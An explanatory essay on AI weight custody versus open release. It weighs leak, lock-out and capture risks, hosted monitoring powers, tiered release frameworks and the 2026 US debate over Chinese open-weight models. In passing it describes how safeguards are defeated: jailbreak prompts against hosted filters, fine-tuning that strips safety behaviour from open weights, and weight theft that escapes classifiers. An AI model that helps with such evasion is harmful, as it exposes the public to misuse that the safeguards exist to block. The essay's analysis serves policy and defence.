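# Few custodians or wide release: who should hold powerful AI models

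## What is being held, who holds it and how custody fails

An AI model like the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers. The company that trains it can keep the file on its own machines and sell answers over the internet, or it can publish the file and let anyone copy it. That decision determines who can use or alter the model and whether anyone can later stop it. Models can now find security holes in software and help with biological research, and people who work on AI policy disagree about which course is more dangerous. If a few organisations keep the strongest models, everyone else depends on them to stay solvent, honest and secure against theft. Publishing the models also makes them available to people nobody would have chosen to trust with them.

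### What a copy is, and what it takes to run one

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) defines a model's weights as the numerical parameters that fix its behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. Training, which is slow and very expensive, sets their values. Nobody can read the weights line by line as a programmer reads source code, but anyone who has the file can change them by fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on new examples that costs a tiny fraction of the original run.

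Copying a model costs almost nothing. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is among the largest models published, with 2.8 trillion weights. At two bytes per weight, the file is about 5.6 terabytes. Storing each weight less precisely, in half a byte, reduces the file to 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone can download the model from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, a site where developers post open models.

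Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models "come with no undo button". The publisher can delete its own copy but not anyone else's. Users can also remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, and Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened them by accident. The publisher is left with the licence, a contract that governs use. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) described the conditions developers now attach, from revenue thresholds to lists of forbidden uses, and said that much of this has never come before a court. Meta's licence ruled out military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

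问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report on the release, stressed that being able to download a model is far from being able to run it at home. The difficulty comes partly from the design. Kimi K3, the July 2026 model on which K3.1 Pro builds, has 896 sub-networks called experts. It uses only 16 at each step, but all 896 must be loaded in the fast memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. The columnist 快刀青衣 (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, calculated the cost of running K3. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, which cost about 17 million yuan (over two million dollars) and draw close to 45 kilowatts, far more than a household supply can deliver.

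People do run the model on less hardware. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's account, describes running it on two servers with eight Nvidia chips each. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) recorded a price of roughly $32,000 a chip in early 2025. At that price the chips come to about half a million dollars, though a user can rent them by the hour instead. The cost keeps out a hobbyist with a laptop, but not a mid-sized company, a well-funded criminal group or any government. Because the hardware is expensive, publishing a model spreads the weights but not the computing power, and whoever owns the most chips can still run the most copies.

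### Degrees of access

"Open" and "closed" are the ends of a range, and most of the important cases lie somewhere between them.

| Level of access | Who has the weights | Who can use the model | Can the developer withdraw it? | Example, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal only | The developer | Its own staff | Yes | Unreleased models at the leading companies |
| Vetted | The developer | Organisations it has approved | Yes | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
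| General hosted access | The developer | Any customer, within safeguards | Yes | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Open weights | Anyone | Anyone with enough computing power | No | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Open source, strictly | Anyone, along with training data and code | As above, and others can rebuild it | No | Olmo 3, from the US institute Ai2 |

The two Claude models in the table share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's launch announcement of 9 November, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations that want Mythos for security work or biomedical research must apply through a verification programme. Anthropic introduced this arrangement in June with version 5. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that, without safeguards, people could misuse the model's abilities in areas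 like cybersecurity to do serious damage. Fable 5 therefore came with classifiers, programs that screen requests and can decline them. Questions on some topics went to a weaker model, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic released Mythos 5, without those classifiers, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government.

Since the two products share a model, most of the difference between them must be in the software around the weights. A thief who copied the weights would not be subject to the classifiers that Fable applies to its customers, and would have something much closer to Mythos.

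Hosting makes this kind of gatekeeping possible. Solaiman and colleagues point out that a company serving a model over the internet can monitor use, limit how fast anyone uses it, check who its users are and block them at any time. Someone running a local copy avoids all these controls. They also note that local users gain privacy, unrestricted fine-tuning, and a model that stays available and unchanged, whereas a hosted one can change without notice.

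Models also move along the range, sometimes fast. About 150 organisations received the first Mythos preview from April on, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). Anthropic had at that point judged no existing safeguards sufficient for general use, but less than three months later it was selling a public version, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted. Moonshot went further in less time. It opened hosted access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, promised in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the full weights by 4 November, and met that deadline.

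### Who holds what in December 2026

Three American companies hold the strongest models that the public can use: Anthropic with Claude, OpenAI with the GPT-6 family and Google with Gemini 4. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares only publicly available models, using scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and Claude Fable 5.2 led that comparison on 3 December. All three companies also have stronger unreleased models, which outsiders have no good way of measuring. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

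Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranks first among open models in Raschka's comparison, about three months behind the leading closed model. DeepSeek, Zhipu (the GLM models), Alibaba (Qwen), Xiaomi (MiMo) and MiniMax have also published weights. In the United States, Amazon published Ergo on 1 December, and Meta, which became known for open models with Llama, now offers open weights in its Muse family. Europe's best-known open developer is Mistral, in Paris. In Switzerland, a public consortium has trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code.

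Some companies restrict some models and release others. Google keeps Gemini's weights private but publishes Gemma's, and OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. Readers therefore can't tell from a developer's name alone which side of the argument its conduct supports.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found on 1 September that the top four models on Artificial Analysis's main index were closed and the next four open. It also looked at which models handled the most text in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Eight of the top ten had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter's data covers only the traffic that customers choose to send through it, which leaves out most direct use of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Still, the ranking shows that open models are heavily used every day and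 that anyone who wants to hold back a capability has to take into account developers in at least two countries.

### Leak, lock-out and capture

A model's custodian is an organisation that holds the model's weights and decides who may use it and how. Custodians can fail in three ways.

A leak happens when the model, or its dangerous use, gets beyond the custodian's control. Suppose a company offers its strongest model only to vetted security firms, and an engineer copies the compressed weights over several nights and sells them to an extortion gang. The company can dismiss the engineer and call the police, but it cannot get the file back, and the gang's copy runs without classifiers. In a milder leak, the weights stay with the company, but somebody finds a prompt that gets past the safeguards of its hosted service (a "jailbreak"), and the company has to close the gap before too many others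 learn it. Theft of the weights is the graver kind of leak. Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, in large part to improve the security around its weights, according to a passage from its chief executive reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

In a lock-out, legitimate users lose access because the custodian collapses, withdraws the model or has to stop. For example, a regional electricity operator might build its intrusion monitoring on a hosted model. If the custodian's board fell out with its chief executive and lenders lost confidence, the service could suddenly shut down, while attackers running an open model on rented chips would be unaffected. Governments can also cause lock-outs. US export controls, which followed the discovery of a jailbreak, interrupted access to Fable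 5 and Mythos 5 within weeks of their launch. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported their return on 1 July.

Capture means that a leader, faction, investor or government turns the model to its own ends. For example, the head of a security service might pressure a developer's chief executive to give one small unit unlogged use of an unreleased model, which the unit then uses to break into an opposition party's computers before an election. The weights would never leave the building, and paying customers would get normal service. Capture may therefore be the hardest of the three to detect from outside, and a low count of known cases is weak evidence that it is rare.

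A remedy for one of these failures can make another worse. Take a model with a single custodian and give nine more organisations a copy. There are now ten buildings to guard and ten staffs to vet, and one lapse anywhere is enough for a leak. A lock-out becomes less likely, because users go without only if all ten holders drop out together, although a single government order covering all of them could still do it. (Reliability theory puts both effects into formulas.)

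With ten custodians, there are ten chief executives someone could pressure, so the capture of at least one model becomes more likely, but the harm depends on what models everyone else has. If the opposition party's own security firm can use a comparable model, it can find and fix the party's vulnerabilities first, and the security service gains much less from the captured one. The other nine models offer little protection if the captured one is a year ahead of them.

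Publishing the weights is the extreme case, in which the developer deliberately produces the same result as the worst leak. Lock-out nearly disappears, because any user with the hardware can keep running the model whatever happens to the developer. Nobody can capture exclusive control of that model any longer, but a government or company with a hundred thousand accelerators can still do far more with it than a university with sixteen.

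### The question

Both courses carry risk, and the choice between them depends on how often custodians fail and how much harm those failures do. Publishing a model means a certain and permanent loss of control, but the harm that follows is uncertain. A custody failure may not happen in any given year, and some failures, especially lock-outs, can end. Holding models back looks sensible if failures are rare and mild, but the case for wider release gets stronger if they are frequent, or if even one plausible failure is a capture that nobody could counter. Because open models are a few months behind, keeping any one model in custody delays an equivalent elsewhere but does not prevent it. A custodian that keeps training stronger models also faces the risk of failure again with each one.

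People can also change the failure rate. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI risk is not fixed and depends on how carefully developers build models, what safeguards they add and whether they are willing to hold a model back. He is a custodian himself and has an interest in the claim. But it applies to custody as much as to anything else a developer does, so a failure rate taken from past conduct is only a starting point.

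Özcan and colleagues propose that developers release each model as widely as its demonstrated safety justifies, rather than choosing between open and closed. Most of the debate, though, is between three other positions. The first is to leave the most dangerous models with a few well-secured organisations, on the grounds that a society can recover from most custodial failures but cannot recall a published file. The second is to release models widely because, the argument goes, no single group deserves trust to govern such a technology alone. Lambert lists this among the motives of open developers. The third is to have several rival holders, each guarding its own weights, so that users can switch when one fails and any company that is captured still has a rival of equal strength.

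## The case for keeping powerful models with a few secured holders

Some capabilities would let a small group kill a great many people, which is why some people want the most dangerous models to stay with a few organisations. A company that hosts a model can watch for that kind of use and stop it, but it can't do this with copies that leave its machines. Governments can also guard, inspect and bargain with five companies, but they can't do the same with fifty thousand people who have downloaded the model.

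### When a small group can do mass harm

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom examines what would follow if mass destruction became easy. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, and writes that "we can invent but we cannot un-invent." Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

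Bostrom's main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of glass and a metal object had been enough to make one. Szilard could have begged his colleagues to keep quiet, but to persuade them he would have had to explain the secret. If a government had banned nuclear physics, some students would have worked out why, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway. After the first cities were destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries and used informers and police raids to enforce the ban, but some people would still have hidden a supply. In the scenario Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and give up electricity.

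Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing grave crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

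Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In a world of eight billion, that is over eight thousand people. The danger they pose depends on how easy a destructive technology is to use and how much damage each use does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead use that year to make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

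Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and its examples are mostly nuclear and biological, but two of its suggestions carry over to AI models. Some dangerous technologies need specialised equipment at first, so screening the few people able to use them can allow time to develop other defences. And a small number of closely monitored providers could make DNA to order, so that not just anyone could own a synthesis machine. Hosted access to an AI model works much like this, since customers get the model's outputs while the provider keeps the model and sees the requests.

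A published model is harder to use than the battery and piece of glass in Bostrom's example, since the user must buy or rent chips to run it. Bostrom regards secrecy as a stopgap at best, because others can rediscover what one group hides. His general remedy is much more drastic, requiring effective global governance and surveillance good enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of either. Someone who accepts his account of the danger should therefore expect custody to delay it but do little else.

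### A nonproliferation policy for AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that states can deter one another by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. They say terrorists are too unpredictable to deter, so governments have to deny them the means of attack. Their example is Aum Shinrikyo, a cult with limited expertise that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. They argue that a similar group could do far worse with step-by-step help from an AI model.

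Supporters of restricting access would put controls on chips, on weights and on the service that customers use. Sellers of advanced chips would need licences that name the recipient, inspectors would check that the chips were where the buyer had declared, and the chips could detect that they had crossed a border and shut down. Developers would vet their employees and limit access to the weights to those who needed it. Hosted models would refuse dangerous requests by default, but a virologist who proved her identity and her reasons could get help that an anonymous new user could not.

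Hendrycks and colleagues want security that stops well-resourced terrorist organisations and insiders who believe that everyone should have the weights. They do not expect it to keep out the best intelligence services. Trying to do that could take years and would drive away foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. Theft by a rival superpower worries them, but they think publication may be a far greater threat, because the weights are then "irreversibly proliferated" and reach groups "far more likely to create bioweapons". On this view, guarding the weights can still be worthwhile after a foreign government has stolen a copy, provided that government guards its copy too.

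The policy depends on a judgement about attack and defence. A new pathogen can spread faster than anyone develops a treatment, and operators of power grids and water plants may leave software unpatched for years. Where defence has the advantage, Hendrycks and colleagues want the technology to spread widely. For open weights they suggest an international agreement that forbids publishing models with the skills of an expert virologist, which would leave most open models alone. They also say that nonproliferation is no permanent solution. It gives governments time to harden infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. (They reject the idea of a single national project to build superintelligence.)

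### What a host can do and a publisher cannot

Suppose five people use a hosted model to plan an attack on a water company, spreading their questions over a dozen accounts so that no single account looks suspicious. The filters may well miss the first few requests. But the host keeps logs, and if an analyst notices the pattern a week later, the host can close the accounts, give the records to the police and adjust the filters for all users. If the group runs its own copy of the model, the developer never sees the requests.

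In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) list the powers a developer loses over each downloaded copy of a model. The table includes most of them and adds content labelling, from *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* by Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026).

| Power | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The host can search its logs for suspicious patterns | The developer sees nothing |
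| Rate limits | The host can cap each customer's use | Only the user's hardware sets a limit |
| Revocation | The host can close an account | The copy keeps working |
| Safeguard updates | The host can change the filters for all customers | Each user decides whether to install a fix |
| Investigation | The host can trace misuse to an account | The developer has no usage record to search |
| Withdrawal | The host can switch the model off | Every copy survives |
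| Content labelling | The host can add a watermark to outputs | The user can leave it out or strip it |

These powers are valuable mainly because nobody can be sure in advance what a model will be able to do. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang notes that in the same month, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. If evaluators discover a dangerous ability three months after launch, a host can still restrict the model. A developer can also publish a hosted model later, once it knows more.

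Toh and Jain point out another weakness of testing before release. Users fine-tune the tested version, merge it with other models and upload the results, which nobody has to test. Tse and colleagues add that people who want to misuse a model do not need the skill to modify it, because one professional team can remove the safeguards and republish the model for everyone else.

The argument is weaker for a model that only repeats what people can already get elsewhere, and Tse and colleagues accept that publishing such a model adds minimal risk. The argument also assumes that hosts use their powers. For example, a host that never searches its logs will not catch the group planning to attack the water company.

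### Closing only the top tier

Few people in this debate propose banning open weights altogether. Toh and Jain want public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to sort models into three tiers. Models for learning would be open to everyone, weights included. Models for research and business would come with registration and usage rules that tighten as capability rises, though some could still have open weights. Only the most capable models, in Tier 3, would be closed to public download. Vetted organisations could use them, and their access would be recorded.

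Officials would score each model on its capability, its autonomy, the field in which people use it, and its declared purpose and safety record. The highest of the four scores would set the tier. A developer could not get a frontier model into the lowest tier by describing it as a tutor for schoolchildren, and a less capable model could be placed in the top tier if it ran for long periods with authority to act on its own.

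The boundary of Tier 3 is hard to draw because Toh and Jain place the tier "at or near the frontier", and the frontier moves. If the tier moves with it, a model becomes eligible for publication as it ages, even though it can still help with a pathogen as much as before. A fixed capability threshold avoids that problem, but more developers reach it every year, and any one of them could publish their model.

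The framework by Tse and colleagues, from November 2026, handles this better. Its source is also notable, because the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI wrote it with Z.AI, the company behind the open GLM models. The framework sorts releases into green, yellow and red zones. Developers publish green models in full, release yellow models in stages or to approved users, and suspend the release of red models. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group through hosted access, and only after safety evaluations to the public as weights.

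Tse and colleagues set the danger threshold lower for open models than for hosted ones because they judge an open model by the worst that a well-resourced user could make of it. The threshold also depends on how much harm a society can absorb. A model that is too dangerous to publish this year might be acceptable once hospitals and software companies have better defences, so under this framework custody could be temporary. But if a published model later turns out to belong in the framework's red zone, the only remaining option is to help others defend against it.

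### Asking a few companies to wait

Defenders of custody also argue that it makes holding back easier. When many holders can each act alone, the least cautious of them decides for everyone, a problem that philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. With few holders, someone can at least ask them all to hold back. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to slow the improvement of their models. He also asked them to admit outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee, much as supervisors sit inside some banks, so that others could check whether the companies kept their promises. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, recorded that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by the night it appeared. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, had dissented two days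 earlier.

Anthropic's postponement of its next training run from November to January was a first test of whether such talk leads to action. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment and related projects. In the passage StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei says no incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

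In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, delaying one training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks this figure is slightly too low. The effect is small because the rest of the company's research continues during the delay.

Amodei's second promise should matter more. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model and found that this would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even a 60-day wait would gain only about four months, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had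 written in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens the offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

These estimates measure only when capabilities arrive and leave out any security Anthropic gains. Six weeks spent protecting the weights could prevent a theft even if the next model is only three days late. But the delay is modest evidence of restraint, and outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a training run and would have spent the weeks on later stages of the work anyway. Embedded evaluators could in principle find out whether that was so.

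The training delay may also have little to do with custody, since few companies could afford a frontier training run even if every existing model were public. The 14-day wait does depend on custody, because Anthropic can keep a new model out of capabilities research only while nobody else has the weights. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China, which would be far harder to arrange if every capable model were public and anyone with enough chips could use it for AI research.

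### What custodians would have to be like

This approach works only if custodians stay secure, stable and well-intentioned for as long as the danger lasts, and nobody knows how long that will be. In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability closes when protection becomes affordable, and for some technologies that may never happen. Hendrycks and colleagues count on governments to use the time well. If water companies, for example, keep running unpatched software, custodians will still have to guard the weights in twenty years.

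Anthropic's explanation for its delay casts some doubt on how secure custodians are. The company decided that its next models needed "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". It deserves credit for saying so, but this means a leading custodian judged its protection too weak for what it was about to build. Toh and Jain concede that weights leak and that some developers will publish regardless of the rules. They claim only that tiers would make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive. Custodians also need to be stable, because whoever takes over a company after a bankruptcy or a boardroom fight also takes over its weights and can drop its promises.

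Keeping the number of holders small protects against people who want destruction for its own sake. At Bostrom's rate of one such person in a million, a company with 5,000 employees has about a 0.5% chance of employing one. But he also describes a vulnerability in which powerful actors with ordinary motives, such as fear of a rival, have an incentive to use a destructive technology. Limiting the number of holders doesn't make those motives rarer, and it gives the technology to the people most exposed to them. Good intentions may not be enough either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead on safety from the front also spurs its competitors towards superintelligence, and that the standard it sets for them is "still woefully inadequate".

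Defenders of custody can concede much of this, because their argument requires only that somebody notices failures and can repair them. It is reasonable to hope for that after an outage or a jailbreak, but much less reasonable after capture, because the person misusing the model may also control the logs.

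## The case for wide release

If capture is the hardest custody failure to repair, it is dangerous for a few organisations to hold far stronger models than everyone else. People who worry most about this danger want developers to publish powerful models, or at least want governments to let them.

### Howard's argument from unequal access

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, gave an early and unusually full version of the argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was replying to a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models, and perhaps licences for the companies that build them.

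Howard compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that its users will do no harm. If a regulator insists on a guarantee, the developer can comply only by keeping the model and selling a restricted service. The developer's staff can still fine-tune the full model, study its internal workings and run it without filters, while customers can do only what the service allows. This gap then widens, because the staff can use each model to build a better one.

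If only a few custodians hold powerful models, anyone who wants power has a reason to seek access to one. Howard expects some people to steal the weights through bribery or blackmail, and others to train their own model, which then cost about $100 million for a leading one. He expects others to seek senior jobs at the companies or at the agency that issues the licences, and he thinks that agency could become the most powerful group in the world.

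Howard also says that weights are too easy to copy for anyone to contain them, which seems to contradict his fear of a monopoly. He answers that the copies go to people with money or few scruples, while the law-abiding public still gets only the filtered service. Suppose a security ministry obtains a full model and floods an election campaign with forged recordings. A newspaper that wants to build a detector needs sample forgeries to test it on, and the filtered service may refuse to make them.

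The argument is strongest if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, which is also the case that most worries supporters of custody. People would then have reason to fight over exclusive access to it. If AI stops improving, Howard thinks licensing would be unnecessary but tolerable.

Howard would hold people liable for harmful uses instead of licensing models, and he would make operators disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. He would also secure equipment an attacker would need, such as desktop DNA printers. These measures take years, and Howard thought there was plenty of time. He cited an estimate that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%, which looks far too low in 2026. He also hoped that volunteers could train models together on gaming computers, but the leading open models still come from companies with large clusters of specialised chips.

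### Dependence, local control and outside scrutiny

The 2026 versions of the argument are more practical. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan compares using a closed model to renting and using an open one to owning. He cites an estimate that three providers handle about 88% of the requests that American businesses' own software sends to AI models. A flaw, a price rise or a government order at one of them would affect thousands of businesses at once, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did when it disabled computers around the world in 2024. Kostanyan works for Reflection, which develops open models. The 88% figure leaves out companies that run a downloaded model on their own machines, so it probably overstates the dependence somewhat.

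In the summer of 2026, export controls interrupted access to Anthropic's strongest models, and around the same time OpenAI scaled back the introduction of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, according to TechCentral.ie's *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (2026). Customers in Dublin or Seoul had no say in either decision. A health ministry that downloads a model can keep patient records on its own servers and keep using the model whatever the US government decides. Kostanyan wants countries to go further and build open models of their own, as Switzerland's public consortium has done.

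Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds the example of a rescue drone, which cannot wait for its data to travel to a distant data centre and back. This is a good reason to publish small models, which few people want to restrict. The sovereignty argument is more relevant to who should hold powerful models, because a country that wants independence will want models close to the frontier.

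Supporters of release also think a model is safer when more people examine it. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from technology companies, calls a small number of closed models "single points of failure" and warns that they can fail without outsiders noticing. Anyone with the weights can test a developer's safety claims without asking permission. Defenders can use an open model for work that a hosted model refuses to do, as the model repository Hugging Face did while investigating a break-in that July.

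By early August the letter had 235 signatories (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out that most of the large companies behind it have a business interest in open models. Anthropic did not sign. In its reply, Amodei agreed that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control, but he thought broad access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders.

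### Three claims that need different evidence

The case for release usually combines three claims. One can be true while the others are false, and different evidence bears on each.

One argument for wide release is that custodians cannot be trusted. To test this, one would count how often custodians have broken promises, lost control of a model or misused it, and assess how bad the results were. The count would include OpenAI's boardroom crisis of 2023 and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Even a poor record would not show that wide release is the remedy, because someone who distrusts every AI company might prefer strict supervision, or several companies that keep one another in check.

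**Custody cannot be enforced for long.** It restricts a capability only until anyone can download a model that equals the custodian's. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open models are four to seven months behind in cyber capability. According to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026), an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

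Those figures make permanent custody of cyber capabilities look hopeless at present. Five months can still be useful, since software companies can fix many security holes in that time. The gap is also short partly because developers are free to publish. If Zhipu and Moonshot stopped releasing weights, the same capability might stay in custody much longer, so supporters of release cannot treat the current gap as fixed.

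**Broad access does more good than harm.** This claim is the hardest to test. Testing it requires comparing the attacks that would not have happened without a release with the attacks that defenders stopped because of it and the ordinary benefits to users. The answer could differ by field. A software company may be able to patch a security flaw within days, whereas Amodei expects defence against an engineered virus to take years even in the best case. The open letter says open models broaden defensive capability, but it gives no measurements.

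If broad access does more good than harm, developers should publish their models even when custodians are honest and their security is perfect. The arguments that custodians can't be trusted and that custody won't last are weaker. Someone could believe that AI companies are unreliable and that their secrets last six months, and still want those six months before an expert virology model becomes public.

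### The American debate over a ban

In July 2026 the debate turned to legal restrictions. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had come close to American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the industry's letter to that shock. The Decoder, summarising the *New York Times*, reported that senior officials had discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. The administration backed off after an outcry from Silicon Valley.

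The critics' simplest objection was that the weights were already public. In a CNBC report quoted by Slashdot, Kyle Chan of Brookings called a ban "ultimately impossible" because anyone can find the weights online, and added that it could raise free-speech problems. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but would still build constitutional protections into any licensing scheme.

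A ban would also have to define what counts as a Chinese model. The Atlantic Council asked how the law would treat a copy on an American company's own servers, a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. The House Homeland Security Committee, which is far more hostile to these models, describes the same difficulty: companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

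Amodei objected that a ban would miss its target, because it would stop law-abiding American businesses from using the models, and they were never likely to attack anyone. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, retorted that Anthropic just wants to ban everything that makes such models good. He has a point about the effect, because compulsory testing would amount to a ban on publishing some models. A hosted model with a dangerous skill might pass a test because of its filters, but users can remove the filters from an open model.

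Since then Washington has mostly tried other approaches. In August the White House exempted open models from its voluntary plan for reviewing advanced AI (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, 2026). A bill that advanced in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI*, 2026). By mid-October the government had not put the Chinese developers on its trade blacklist over claims that they had copied American models (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

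In late November there was still no general ban on Chinese models. The administration was considering a rule that would make companies disclose on their websites that they use them, according to a Reuters story in ChinaTechNews, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Two days after that story, the House committees recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also proposed an American open-weight programme, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

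This debate was about who may use models that are already public. Limiting the release of new models is a different policy, and in one respect it is easier to enforce, because only a few companies can train a frontier model and governments know who they are. But several of these companies are in China, where American law cannot stop a release. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still help if they apply at the right chokepoints. Amodei favors controlling chips, which developers need to train a model.

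### Releases that nobody can undo

The companies behind the open letter concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released. Kostanyan responds by asking how much new capability a release adds. That may be very little for the tenth model with a given skill, but not for the first, whose release then makes later ones seem harmless.

Howard answers that concentrated power is also hard to reverse. He cites leaded petrol, which stayed on sale for decades because it was profitable. But governments eventually banned it, and no government can do the same to a model file with copies in fifty countries. His comparison holds only if a captured model could make its holder's power permanent, for example by giving a regime surveillance that no opposition could evade. Howard thinks this is possible. Amodei also fears permanent repression, but his remedy is to keep chips away from authoritarian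 governments.

### Help for the least capable attackers

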